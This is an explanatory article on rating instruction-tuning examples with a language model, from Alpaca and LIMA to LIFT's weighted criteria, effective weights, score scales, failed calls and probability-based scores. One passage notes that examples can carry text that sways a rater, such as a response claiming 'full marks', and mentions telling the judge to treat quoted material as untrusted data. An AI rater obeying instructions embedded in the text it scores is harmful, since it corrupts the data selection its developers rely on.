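# Rating instruction-tuning data with a large language model, and how the ratings compare with human annotation

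## Why language models came to rate training examples

A language model pretrained on large amounts of text is good at continuing a passage, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Instruction tuning turns it into an assistant by training it further on requests paired with answers to imitate. Since 2023, developers have often had a strong language model, the rater, score these training examples for qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and have then trained on the examples that scored well. Without a rater, they would need annotators, people who score or correct examples, to do this work.

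### What an example teaches

*Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for selecting instruction-tuning data, describes the usual form of an example as an instruction, an input (which may be empty) and a response. The instruction might be "Summarise this notice in one sentence." The input is the notice: "The library will close at 5 p.m. on Friday while engineers repair the heating. It will open again at 9 a.m. on Monday." The response is "The library closes at 5 p.m. on Friday for heating repairs and reopens at 9 a.m. on Monday."

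For training, software joins the three parts into one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model predicts each token of the response from everything before it, and training adjusts the model so that the token actually there becomes more probable. If the sequence is $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the response begins at token $t$, training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=t}^{n} \log P(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})$$

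The instruction and the input come before $t$, so the model reads them but gets no training in producing them.

This sum does not measure whether the response is true. If the response had wrongly given Tuesday as the reopening day, training would have raised the probability of "Tuesday" after similar notices just as readily. The model picks up habits in the same way. If every response in the set opens with a compliment to the user, the trained model will open with compliments too.

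### From 52,000 examples to 1,000

In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues showed in *Alpaca* that a developer could get tens of thousands of examples cheaply. They took 175 instruction–answer pairs that people had written, prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce more like them, and ended with 52,000 examples for less than $500. Tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them took three hours and cost under $100. In a blind comparison by the five student authors, the tuned model, also called Alpaca, won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89.

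Alpaca learned the style of its source model, text-davinci-003, as well as its skills. Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, which Taori and colleagues attributed to text-davinci-003's short outputs. The training data also contained errors that Alpaca could learn. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) later reported many incorrect or irrelevant responses among the 52,000 examples.

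Two months after Alpaca was released, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provided evidence that tuning could work with far less data. Zhou and colleagues tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples: 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, 200 they wrote themselves, and 50 adapted from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowd workers compared the model's answers with those of other systems on 300 test prompts. They tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and in 43% of cases they rated its answer equal to or better than that of GPT-4, then the strongest model available. Zhou and colleagues hypothesized that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that tuning mostly teaches it which format and style to answer in, for which a thousand good examples might be enough.

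This does not quite establish that sifting a large set works. Zhou and colleagues gathered their 1,000 examples from sources other than Alpaca, mostly text by human writers, so the two sets differ in who wrote the responses as well as in size. A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer. The team tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, one on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and one on 2,000 unfiltered answers, and used ChatGPT as a judge, a language model that grades the trained models' answers. The model trained on filtered data scored half a point higher on a six-point scale, while enlarging the filtered set up to sixteenfold brought no further gain. The filters required a good vote score from the site's users, set limits on length, and removed answers that were in the first person or referred to other answers, but they did not test for correctness. The half-point gain therefore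 reflects both better content and a more assistant-like style, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

Still, choosing examples now looked worthwhile. LIMA's approach did not look repeatable, though, and Zhou and colleagues describe the effort as significant and hard to scale up.

### Why people did not score everything

If an annotator needs two minutes to read and score an example, Alpaca's 52,000 examples take about 1,730 hours, which is most of a working year for one person. Scoring each example twice, to see whether annotators agree, doubles that. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, a single pass costs about $52,000, more than a hundred times what Taori and colleagues paid to generate the set. Alpaca is now a small part of the available data. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a benchmark from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, covers more than 120 public datasets with over 40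 million examples in total, which would take about 1.3 million hours to score at the same pace.

Two minutes is probably too little time to catch the errors that matter most. Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models are better at writing eloquent wrong answers, which people find harder to detect. One of Alpaca's answers, for example, named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. The city is the country's largest and was its capital until 1974, so an annotator who half remembers the geography will let the answer through. An annotator who looks up the facts will need more than two minutes for the longer answers in the set. Chen and colleagues offer this argument as a motive for their method but do not measure how often annotators miss such errors. The model that rates the answers may also lack the facts needed to catch them.

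Humans examined the examples for Alpaca-cleaned, which Chen and colleagues credit as the first project to filter Alpaca. Early evidence that a language model's judgments resembled people's made it look like a plausible replacement for human annotators. Zhou and colleagues compared their own judgments with those of crowd workers and GPT-4 on which answer was better in each of 50 pairs. They counted one point of agreement for the same verdict and half a point when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 78% between GPT-4 and the crowd workers, 79% between GPT-4 and Zhou's team, 78% within Zhou's team and 82% among the crowd workers. The sample was small, and choosing between two answers is a different task from scoring a single training example, but a developer facing 1,730 hours of annotation could reasonably find the results encouraging.

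### The missing yardstick

In *Rethinking the Instruction Quality* (December 2023), a paper largely from Microsoft, Xu, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 score each example in an instruction dataset for accuracy, explanation, clarity and difficulty. They argued that professional annotators would cost too much for a dataset of that size, and that there is a "lack of official quantitative metrics" for the quality of instruction data.

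Cost is a good reason to replace human annotators with something cheaper. But the lack of a metric is a problem for annotators and GPT-4 alike, so switching to GPT-4 does not solve it. The developer still has to decide what the scores should mean, write that into a prompt, and accept how the model applies it.

Some official metrics for data quality have appeared since. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), whose second part came out in November 2024, sets out a data quality model and a list of measurable characteristics, and explains how to report them. It covers analytics and machine learning in general, for organisations of every type, rather than instruction tuning in particular. China has a specification for evaluating "high-quality datasets", with 17 indicators in three dimensions: the dataset's documentation, the data's quality,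 and how the data performs when a model uses it. According to ChemXplore's *Sinopec Dataset Achieves MIIT Quality Certification*, a dataset from the oil company Sinopec scored above 90 points for standard format, consistency and cleanliness. A Chinese draft plan, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for high-quality datasets for every stage of AI development, including instruction tuning.

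*OpenDataArena* is the closest thing to a standard measure for instruction data, but it ranks whole datasets, not individual examples. Its team tunes the same few base models on one dataset at a time, with fixed settings, and ranks the datasets by how well the resulting models do on 22 benchmarks. This ranking can't show a developer which of 52,000 examples to keep. The team also publishes scores for individual examples, but these come partly from language-model raters.

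So the gap that Xu and colleagues described remains open for single examples. In October 2026, Wu's survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* found no consensus definition of data quality. The same month, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano called the meaning of quality in instruction data "still murky" in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*.

### Two meanings of quality

Much of the confusion comes from using the word "quality" in two senses. Sometimes it means what a careful reader can see in the example: the instruction is clear, and the response is correct, coherent, relevant and meets every constraint in the request. Qin and colleagues use the word only in this sense. At other times it means the example's effect on the model that trains on it, which Qin and colleagues call importance and Wu calls value. Here, *visible quality* refers to the first sense and *training value* to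 the second.

An example can teach one model much more than another, although its visible quality is the same for both. Any reader will give full marks to the response "Dodoma" for the question "What is the capital of Tanzania?" Treat the response as a single token, and suppose a model already assigns it a probability of 0.99. The loss is $-\ln 0.99$, about 0.01. The push that training gives to the token's score is proportional to one minus the probability, also 0.01, so the example teaches this model almost nothing. For a weaker model that gives "Dodoma" a probability of 0.10, the loss is 2.3 and the push is 0.90, ninety times as strong.

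Training value has to mean a change in downstream performance, that is, in how well the trained model does on tests. How much an example changes the model doesn't measure this, because a bad example can also change it a good deal. If the response were "Dar es Salaam", to which the better-informed model gives a probability of, say, 0.01, the loss would rise to 4.6, and training on that example would make the model considerably worse.

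Easy questions can also be useful. If Zhou and colleagues are right that tuning mainly teaches format, an example about a fact the model already knows may still help, provided the manner of the response is new to it. The rest of the training set matters too, because a second copy of even a perfect example adds almost nothing. Unlike visible quality, training value therefore depends on the model and the other examples in the set as well as on the example itself.

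Necula and colleagues define quality as training value, and their experiment suggests how much that can differ from correctness. They sorted the examples in a dataset by each of four simple measures, divided each ranking into three bins with about equal numbers of tokens, and tuned a separate model on each bin. They did this with two base models and two datasets, for a total of 48 training runs. The best predictor of training value was the length of the response divided by the length of the prompt, which a program can compute without checking whether the response is right. A measure of how closely the response and prompt match in meaning predicted training value less well. On one dataset, FLAN, training on the middle bin for this measure worked better than training on the top bin, but that advantage disappeared once the researchers removed the examples with the highest length ratios.

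The finding is narrower than it may sound. Necula and colleagues explain it roughly as follows. The training signal comes mainly from the response, so with a fixed budget of tokens, a bin of relatively long responses provides more of that signal. The clear differences between bins were in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text. When a judge graded the models' answers, the bins' scores overlapped heavily. Perplexity is a doubtful guide here, because Zhou and colleagues had found that LIMA's perplexity got worse with further training while its answers got better.

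An example's training value could be measured directly, without reading the example, by training the model with it and without it. Doing so for each of Alpaca's 52,000 examples, at three hours a run, would take almost 18 years on the original machine and cost up to $5 million at the original price. The effect of a single example would also most likely be too small to distinguish from random variation between runs. As a shortcut, *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) puts the example into the prompt as a demonstration and measures how much it helps the model with a range of other hard tasks.

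The rating model's prompt usually contains the instruction, the input and the response, but nothing about the model that will train on them. Its score can therefore, at best, estimate the quality visible in the text. A developer who selects examples by that score assumes that visible quality predicts how useful an example will be for training.

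## Choosing the criteria and their weights

Visible quality has several parts, so a developer has to decide which ones the rater will score and how much each will count. Xu and colleagues set both in the prompt for their method, LIFT (LLM Instruction Fusion Transfer). GPT-4 gives each example up to 100 points: 15 for clarity, 25 for difficulty, 25 for explanations and 35 for accuracy. They write that they based these weights on each criterion's contribution to overall quality, but they describe no measurement of those contributions, so the weights are probably best understood as an opinion about what matters.

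### What the four criteria measure

Clarity and difficulty describe the instruction, while explanations and accuracy describe the response, so an example can earn 40 of its 100 points for its instruction alone.

The clarity criterion asks GPT-4 to score how effectively the instruction conveys the problem. This is the easiest of the four criteria to rate because all the evidence is in the text. There is still some room for interpretation, since "Sort this list" is clear enough to someone who assumes ascending order but vague to someone who wonders what to do with ties. A developer who wants the trained model to handle vague requests may not want to penalise vague instructions at all.

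Difficulty means the complexity of the problem. GPT-4 is given the problem but no record of who has solved it, and the prompt does not specify whether to judge difficulty for a schoolchild, for GPT-4 or for the model that will train on the example. In *OpenDataArena*, the raters score difficulty for "a typical advanced LLM", which specifies the solver but may not suit a developer who is tuning a small model. Raters also have to decide what makes a problem hard. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025), which scores training data on 11 dimensions, lists abstract concepts, technical content and reasoning in several stages as sources of difficulty. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand takes many stages but involves nothing abstract, so two reasonable raters could give it very different scores.

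The explanations criterion gives higher scores to more detailed and comprehensive explanations "alongside any code provided". This always favours beginners, who may need to know what a loop does, over experienced programmers, who may only want a line on why the algorithm is the right one. The criterion also works badly for an instruction such as "Answer in one word", where a detailed explanation would violate the instruction.

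Accuracy carries the most points, but GPT-4 has the least evidence for judging it. It gets no reference answer or test results, so it has to recall the answer or work it out. It is also unclear whether a response must be complete to count as accurate. When Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT rate accuracy alone, from 0 to 5, "George Washington" scored 5.0 as the answer to who was the first US president. A correct one-line definition of a bicameral legislature scored only 4.0, because ChatGPT marked it down for lacking additional information or examples. A list of seven Californian crops also scored 4.0, although the instruction was to list at least seven. Chen and colleagues kept only examples that scored 4.5 or more, so both of these correct answers were excluded. An empty response to a request for a company logo scored 2.0, with the comment that there was nothing to evaluate.

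### How a wrong answer can come out ahead

One example pairs the question "What is the capital of Tanzania?" with the response "Dodoma." Another asks for a program that finds the cheapest route between two towns on a network of one-way roads, some of which pay the driver a subsidy. Its response is long and carefully explained, but it uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard route-finding method that can fail when a road has a negative cost. The scores below are made up but plausible under LIFT's criteria.

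| Criterion | Maximum | Dodoma | Route program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Difficulty | 25 | 8 | 22 |
| Explanations | 25 | 5 | 23 |
| Accuracy | 35 | 35 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 62 | 68 |

A developer who ranks by total score keeps the route program first. It scores 25 points lower than the Dodoma response on accuracy and one point lower on clarity, but 32 points higher on difficulty and explanations combined. Those two criteria are worth 50 points together and accuracy is worth 35, so they can outweigh a large loss on accuracy. A response with no accuracy points could still score 65 and rank above the Dodoma response.

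The ranking also has its effect among totals in the sixties. Most of the totals Xu and colleagues obtained were between 60 and 100, and they kept 10,000 of the 12,000 code examples they had at that stage, so they mainly used the scores to choose which examples at the bottom to drop. They also added a bonus for length, which would widen the route program's lead.

A model that already knows the capital of Tanzania learns almost nothing from the Dodoma example, which is a reason to rate difficult examples higher. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tests whether difficult examples are more useful in general by training models on difficult subsets, from 1% to 75% of a dataset, and on random samples of the same sizes. But rating difficult examples higher makes sense only if their responses are correct. Training on the route program's response makes the model more likely to use a wrong method, however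 difficult the question is.

One solution is to set a minimum accuracy score. If the developer requires 28 of the 35 points, the route program is excluded, whatever its other scores. The Dodoma example is kept with its 62 points and still ranks below harder questions with correct answers, as someone who values difficulty would want. The drawback is that the criterion with the least evidence behind it can now exclude an example on its own. If the rater gives a correct response 27 points for accuracy, the example is dropped, however good the rest of it is. A request for a poem has no correct answer, so the developer also has to decide what accuracy means for such requests or exempt them from the minimum.

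Setting a minimum for accuracy requires a separate accuracy score, but LIFT's prompt has GPT-4 begin with only the total. *DETECT* (2025), which deals with simplified German texts, gives another reason to score each criterion separately. Simplicity and faithfulness to the original meaning often trade off, but a joint scoring guide can be written as if all qualities improve together. Difficulty and accuracy probably trade off too, since hard questions get more wrong answers. *DETECT* rates each criterion separately and combines the scores with a weighted formula. For training data, the separate scores are useful, but a weighted sum would again let difficulty make up for errors.

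The other repair is to multiply instead of adding, and here it matters what gets multiplied. Suppose the developer turns each score into a fraction of its maximum and multiplies all four:

- Dodoma: 0.93 × 0.32 × 0.20 × 1.00 = 0.06
- Route program: 0.87 × 0.88 × 0.92 × 0.29 = 0.20

This is worse than adding. The route program now has more than three times Dodoma's score, because multiplication punishes an easy question and a short answer as severely as a wrong one. What does work is to multiply only by accuracy. With $c$, $d$, $e$ and $a$ for the points on clarity, difficulty, explanations and accuracy,

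$$Q = \frac{a}{35}\,(c + d + e)$$

Dodoma then gets 1 × 27 = 27, and the route program gets 10/35 × 58, or about 17. A small error lowers the score a little and a completely wrong response scores zero, so there is no cut-off where a single point decides the outcome.

If all four scores had been multiplied together, the weights would also have had no effect on the ranking, because doubling the points available for accuracy would double every example's overall score. Something similar can happen when the scores are added.

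### Stated and effective weights

A sum ranks examples by the differences between their scores. If every example gets 33 points for accuracy, those 33 points cancel in any comparison, and accuracy has no influence on the ranking even though it has the largest stated weight. Consider three examples:

| Example | Clarity | Difficulty | Explanations | Accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 8 | 18 | 33 | 72 |
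| B | 13 | 15 | 15 | 33 | 76 |
| C | 13 | 22 | 18 | 33 | 86 |

The order is C, B, A. If the developer doubles the weight of accuracy, each example gains another 33 points, so the order stays the same.

A natural way to measure the effective weight of a criterion is its share of the variation in the totals. If $s_k$ is the number of points on criterion $k$ and $Q$ is the total,

$$w_k = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s_k, Q)}{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}$$

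and the shares add up to 1. The totals in the table have a mean of 78, so they deviate from it by −6, −2 and 8. The squares of these deviations sum to 104. The difficulty scores deviate from their own mean by −7, 0 and 7, and multiplying these by the deviations of the totals gives 42 + 0 + 56 = 98. Difficulty therefore has an effective weight of 98/104, or 94%, where its stated weight was 25%. Explanations have the other 6%, and accuracy and clarity have none.

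Real ratings also crowd together like this, though perhaps not to the same extent. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, report that ChatGPT tends to give most examples similar scores when it rates them one at a time. In AlpaGasus, about 39,000 of Alpaca's 52,002 examples scored at least 4.0 for accuracy, and only 9,229 scored at least 4.5. Because ChatGPT's scores moved in half-point steps, some 30,000 examples, well over half the dataset, must have scored exactly 4.0. For LIFT, Xu and colleagues plot only the distribution of the totals, which is not enough to work out the effective weights.

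A developer can find the effective weights by rating a few hundred examples and calculating the shares before paying to rate the rest. The weights depend on the dataset as well as the rater, so the calculation is worth repeating for each new dataset. Developers usually correct the weights by dividing each criterion's scores by their standard deviation before applying the intended weights, which gives every criterion the same spread. But if nearly all the responses are correct, the remaining one-point differences in accuracy may be mostly noise, and the division magnifies that noise's effect on which examples are kept. If all the accuracy scores are identical, rescaling can't separate the examples, and neither can a minimum accuracy score, because every example would pass or every example would fail.

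### What other schemes would keep

Chen and colleagues avoid weights by rating a single quality. Their prompt has a blank for it, which they filled with "accuracy" for their main experiments. Dodoma would most likely get full marks, as "George Washington" did, and the route program would be removed if ChatGPT noticed the flaw. Correct answers to hard questions get no preference over correct answers to easy ones, so the selected set may contain a lot of easy questions. The choice of word also matters a good deal. With "helpfulness" in the blank, they trained on about 2,000 examples rather than 9,229, although the cut-off also affects the size of the selection.

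Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) introduced the DS2 method in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*. Its prompt leaves out accuracy and has the rater score rarity, complexity and informativeness from 1 to 10, then give an overall rating on the same scale. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) reuses this prompt but takes only the overall rating, compressed to a scale of 0 to 5, as the quality score. The three criteria have no stated weights in that score, so how they are combined depends on the rater.

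Pang and colleagues say that their scoring also takes correctness into account, but the prompt does not mention it, and some of their published ratings suggest that it has little effect. The correct response "15% of 100 is 15" scored 1 on the scale of 0 to 5. For a question about the colour of Mars, "Rusty Red" scored 2 and a full sentence about the Red Planet scored 5. A response that wrongly denied that Donald Trump had been shot in 2024 also scored 5, though a human gave it 1. The rater's training data may not have covered the shooting. This scheme would probably discard the Dodoma answer and keep the route program, unless the later steps of DS2, which correct suspicious scores, caught the mistake.

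Liu and colleagues' method, Deita, multiplies a score for the complexity of the instruction by a score for the quality of the response. To build the quality scale, they had ChatGPT improve the responses from 2,000 Alpaca examples over five rounds, then rank and score the six versions of each. They then trained a smaller model to predict the scores. The rewriting aimed mainly at helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and detail. Correctness is not on that list, so the trained scorer may well give high marks to elaborate responses even when they are wrong.

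Multiplying the scores does not prevent this. Suppose both scores run from 1 to 6. The Dodoma example gets 1 for complexity and a generous 6 for quality, for a product of 6. The route program gets 5 for complexity, and even if the scorer spots the flaw and gives it only 2 for quality, the product is 10. Liu and colleagues' formula does favour balanced scores, so 3 × 4 ranks above 1 × 6 although both pairs add up to 7.

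*OpenDataArena* gives one group of scores for the question alone and another for the question with its answer, and does not add them up. A developer therefore has to write a rule for which examples to keep. Separate scores help with the route program, which would score high on the question but low on the correctness of the pair. This suggests keeping the question and replacing the answer, which a LIFT total of 68 does not indicate. For Dodoma, the scores would show an easy question with a correct answer, and the developer could decide how many such examples to include.

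### When accuracy can be checked

A program can test whether some responses are accurate, so those responses don't need an accuracy rating. Xu and colleagues measured their trained models' coding ability on two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, by running each model's code and calculating the share of problems it solved at the first attempt. For the accuracy of the code in the training data, however, they relied on GPT-4's rating. Benchmark problems come with tests, but a typical training example contains only an instruction and a response, so someone would have had to write the tests first.

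A single test can show the error in the route program. Suppose the road from A to B costs 2, the road from A to C costs 3, and the road from C to B pays the driver 2. The cheapest route from A to B goes through C and costs 1. Dijkstra's algorithm settles on 2 for B before it has processed the roads out of C, so the program prints 2. The test has to include a subsidy, because the program is always right on networks without one, and a developer who tested only those would pass it as correct.

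Questions with a known answer, such as mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and simple facts, allow a similar check. If the reference answer is "Dodoma", a program can compare the strings. Comparing strings isn't enough if the reference answer is 0.5 and the response ends with "one half". *OpenDataArena* uses specialised verification models to extract and compare answers on most of its benchmarks outside coding. One of its scores for training data, the fail rate, is the share of a dataset's responses that such a model flags as incorrect, irrelevant or failing to answer. This is still a model's judgement, but a reference answer makes it much easier than deciding from scratch whether a response is right.

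Where a check exists, it can replace the accuracy score and serve as the minimum requirement, so the rater can focus on clarity and explanations. A program can also replace the rater's score for anything else it can measure. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026), a general system for scoring texts, prompts a language model once per criterion but calculates word counts and reading ease directly.

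The checks are imperfect. Reference answers can be wrong, and a response can reach the right number through faulty working, which the model would then learn.

Many requests, such as those for career advice, an essay, or a plan for a day in New Delhi, have no test and no reference answer. Others allow only a partial check. For the summary of the library notice, a program can confirm that the response is one sentence long and names the right days, but a rater still has to judge whether it leaves out something a visitor needs to know.

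## Prompting the rater and obtaining usable scores

The summary of the library notice still needs a rater, as do most examples in a general dataset. To get a score, the developer has to write a prompt, read a number from the rater's reply, and decide what to do when the reply has no usable number. LIFT is a useful example because Xu and colleagues published their whole prompt and described the problems they had with it.

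### LIFT's prompt

The prompt lists the four criteria with their points, shows three scored examples, and ends with the example GPT-4 must rate. Just before that example, Xu and colleagues tell GPT-4 to score the four criteria, add the scores, write the total alone on the first line, and explain it on the next. They also include the line "Try to avoid getting a full score as much as possible."

GPT-4 gave nearly everything a high total anyway. An instruction like this probably can't achieve much, because GPT-4 sees one example at a time. If it obeys by taking five points off every total, the ranking stays the same. The DS2 prompt has a similar problem. Pang and colleagues ask the rater to spread out its scores when "multiple samples have similar qualities", but each prompt contains only one sample.

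The text being rated can also interfere with scoring, because training examples are full of instructions. A weak rater that reads "Summarise this notice in one sentence" may write a summary instead of a score, and it could be swayed by a response that contains the words "full marks". Necula and colleagues faced the same risk when they had a judge grade their trained models' answers, so they told it that the material was untrusted quoted data. A rater's prompt can include the same warning in a few words.

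### The scale

A 100-point scale like LIFT's allows fine distinctions, but nobody can describe the difference between 71 and 74. A short scale can have a description for each level. On the 0-to-4 correctness scale in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), 2 means a mix of correct and incorrect information, and 3 means mostly correct with a little missing. ChatGPT could have used such descriptions to decide how much to deduct for the brief but correct answers in AlpaGasus. However, a short scale produces more ties. With 50,000 examples on five levels, the average level holds 10,000, so a developer who wants the best 5,000 can't find them from the score alone.

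Pang and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both. They had the rater score from 1 to 10, then merged 1 to 4 into one level and 9 and 10 into another, and renumbered the resulting six levels 0 to 5. They avoided asking for 0 to 5 directly because raters then tend to give most examples a 3 and miss small differences, especially among the better examples. The longer scale helped only some raters. GPT-4o-mini spread its scores over the middle of the range, but scores from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B still clustered at 3, which was 7 on the original scale. Merging the low scores does little harm, since the developer will discard those examples anyway. Merging 9 and 10 is harder to justify because it removes a distinction among the examples most likely to be kept.

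Prompts with longer scales also need to discourage raters from favoring certain scores. One prompt in *CARE* (2026), which covers methods for combining several raters' scores, uses a scale of 0 to 100. It tells the rater to use the whole range and to avoid defaulting to 50 or rounding to multiples of 5, which would leave only 21 possible scores.

### Scored examples

Xu and colleagues added three hand-scored examples, one each of poor, average and high quality. These give GPT-4 a reference point for scoring and show that low scores are acceptable.

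Each example appears with a score but no reason for it, so GPT-4 has to infer why the poor one scored low. If the poor example is short and the good one long, length explains the scores as well as correctness does. A developer can guard against this by choosing a long, well-presented wrong answer, such as the route program, as the poor example and a brief correct answer, such as "Dodoma", as a higher-scoring one.

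With the scored examples and the request for an explanation in the prompt, most totals followed a roughly normal distribution, and Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that the two measures worked. They did not compare the prompt with and without each measure, so it is unclear how much either one contributed.

### Reasons before or after the score

Xu and colleagues asked for an explanation partly so that GPT-4 would check its own reasoning, but their template puts the total score on the first line, before the explanation. If GPT-4 finds an error in the route program while explaining, it can't go back and lower the score. It also has to add up four scores that it has not written down. The request for an explanation may still make GPT-4 more careful, because GPT-4 reads it before giving the score.

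The obvious fix is to ask for the reasons first, then the four scores, and have a program add them up. *DeepInstructor* (2026), a system for evaluating research ideas, goes further and uses two calls, one to write a comment on the idea and another to turn the comment into a score using scored examples. The stated reason is that asking for scores directly produced poorly calibrated and highly compressed results.

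Reason-first prompts do not always work better. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the researchers had OLMo2-32B grade short continuations of text from 0 to 2, and its grades agreed better with human annotations when it gave the score before the explanation. Putting the score first also let them drop the explanation, which cut each reply from about 150 tokens to 10. Perhaps reasons help when the rater has to work something out, such as whether Dijkstra's algorithm can handle subsidies, and matter less when the answer is obvious. Neither experiment used training examples, so it makes sense to test both orders on a small sample scored by hand.

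Many current models reason at length before they write a visible reply. When one of these is the rater, LIFT's template does less harm, because the total comes after the hidden reasoning. The explanation still comes too late to affect the total, and the developer pays for both the reasoning and the explanation. The order in the prompt still matters for models that do not reason first, including many small and cheap ones.

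### Reading the number

A program can read LIFT's total from the first line if GPT-4 follows the format. If GPT-4 instead replies, "On a scale of 1 to 100, I would give this 85," a program that accepts only a bare number will find no score, and one that takes the first number will record a score of 1.

Pang and colleagues ask for the reply in JSON, a text format that labels each value, so the program can look up the overall rating by name. Necula and colleagues also pass a schema, a formal description of the permitted reply, to the company that runs the model, which makes the replies easier to parse. The schema doesn't ensure that the score is good. The reasons can influence the score only if their field comes before the score field.

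### A missing score is not a low score

Some of Xu and colleagues' calls to GPT-4 failed because of connection errors or rate limits. The software recorded the failed calls as scores of 0, and these zeros appear as small bumps at the bottom of the published distributions.

If a failed call is recorded as a score of 0, the example will rank near the bottom even if it is excellent. The zeros also distort the mean and standard deviation of the whole dataset. Suppose the real totals have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 8, and 1% of calls fail. The mean drops only to 79.2, but the standard deviation rises to 11.3. A developer who divides scores by their standard deviation before weighting them would then give too little weight to whichever score had the failures.

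Losing even 1% of the data to failed calls can matter, because failures often aren't random. Long examples are more likely to exceed a length limit, and some topics trigger safety filters. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes safeguards that can block biology and cybersecurity queries or pass them to less capable models. If blocked calls are recorded as zeros, filtering by score could remove most of a dataset's biology examples. If another model answers instead, part of the dataset has a different rater, so it helps to store the model's name with each score.

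The software should leave a failed score blank and try again later. If the example keeps failing, the developer can send it to another rater or review it personally. A score outside the scale, such as 110 out of 100, is also a failure, and lowering it to 100 would record an error as a perfect score. Frequent failures cast doubt on the rater itself. *CARE* excludes any model for which more than 10% of the scores on a dataset are missing or out of range.

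### When scores crowd at the top

Even when the replies are clean, the scores may not separate good examples from excellent ones. This ceiling effect gets worse as the data improve. In *Clustering and Ranking*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two large Qwen models rate 2,000 examples from a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4, and more than 1,800 got a perfect score. A developer who wants the best 200 would need another way to choose among these, and choosing at random would make the ratings almost useless.

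Showing the rater several examples at once makes differences easier to see. Liu and colleagues did this for Deita, putting all six versions of an instruction or response in one prompt. In one case, where the instruction was to name a book about a political movement, four versions of the response all got 4.5 when scored one at a time but got 2, 3, 4 and 5 when scored together.

The four responses differ mainly in how much they praise the book. None names its author, and the two with the highest scores leave out the first part of the title. Another instruction was to write three lines for a poem, and the top-scoring response has about nine. Ranking clearly spread the scores out, but in these examples it did so by giving more elaborate responses higher scores, even when they broke the instruction.

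Liu and colleagues also tested whether selecting by the finer scores gave better training data. From each of two pools of 50,000 examples, they picked 6,000 by quality score, tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them, and had GPT-4 grade its answers out of 10. On the weaker pool, direct scoring gave 4.44, random selection 4.93 and the ranking method 5.29. On the better pool, the figures were 5.61, 5.84 and 5.85, so the ranking method did better than direct scoring but only about as well as random selection.

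The simplest form of this idea is to compare examples in pairs. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, note that comparisons are generally more stable than single scores, but that models tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. When Ge and colleagues compared trained models' answers in pairs, they ran each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. An answer won if it came out ahead both times, or if it came out ahead once and tied once.

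A set of 50,000 examples has about 1.25 billion possible pairs, so a developer can compare only a sample. In *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, each verdict adjusts the scores slightly, and over many comparisons the scores settle at reasonable values even if some verdicts are wrong. Ten comparisons per example would take 250,000 pairs, or 500,000 calls if the model judges each pair in both orders, which is ten times as many calls as scoring each example on its own. A good poem is also hard to compare with a good program, so pairs work best when both responses answer the same instruction.

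Averaging several ratings also breaks ties. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 in quarter-point steps. The two models gave the same score only 16.7% of the time and differed by 0.54 points on average. If the raters' errors are independent, averaging $n$ ratings divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so four ratings cut it in half. Averaging can't separate examples that every rater gives full marks, or correct a mistake that all the raters share.

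### Using the probabilities behind a score

Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. If the developer can read the probabilities of "1" to "5", a single call yields much more than one whole number. Suppose the probabilities for two examples, rescaled to add up to 1, are these:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
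| Example B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The most probable score is 4 for both, so ordinary rating would probably produce a tie. The expected score multiplies each score $k$ by its probability $p_k$ and adds up the results:

$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k$$

For A this is 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.30 + 1.80 + 2.00 = 4.18. For B it is 0.02 + 0.16 + 1.20 + 1.80 + 0.25 = 3.43. A ranks clearly higher, as it should, because the model put most of its probability on 4 and 5 for A but on 3 and 4 for B.

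Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *SelectIT* (2024), use the probabilities differently. They take the most probable score $s$ and multiply it by the average gap between its probability and those of the other scores:

$$S = s \times \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \lvert p_i - p_s \rvert$$

where $K$ is the number of scores on the scale. This rewards confidence. For A and B the gaps add up to 1.25 in both cases, so both get 4 × 1.25/4 = 1.25 and the tie remains. The formula takes no account of whether the rest of the probability lies above or below the top choice. It also lets certainty make up for low quality: an example that the model rates 2 with a probability of 0.95 gets about 1.9 and ranks above A.

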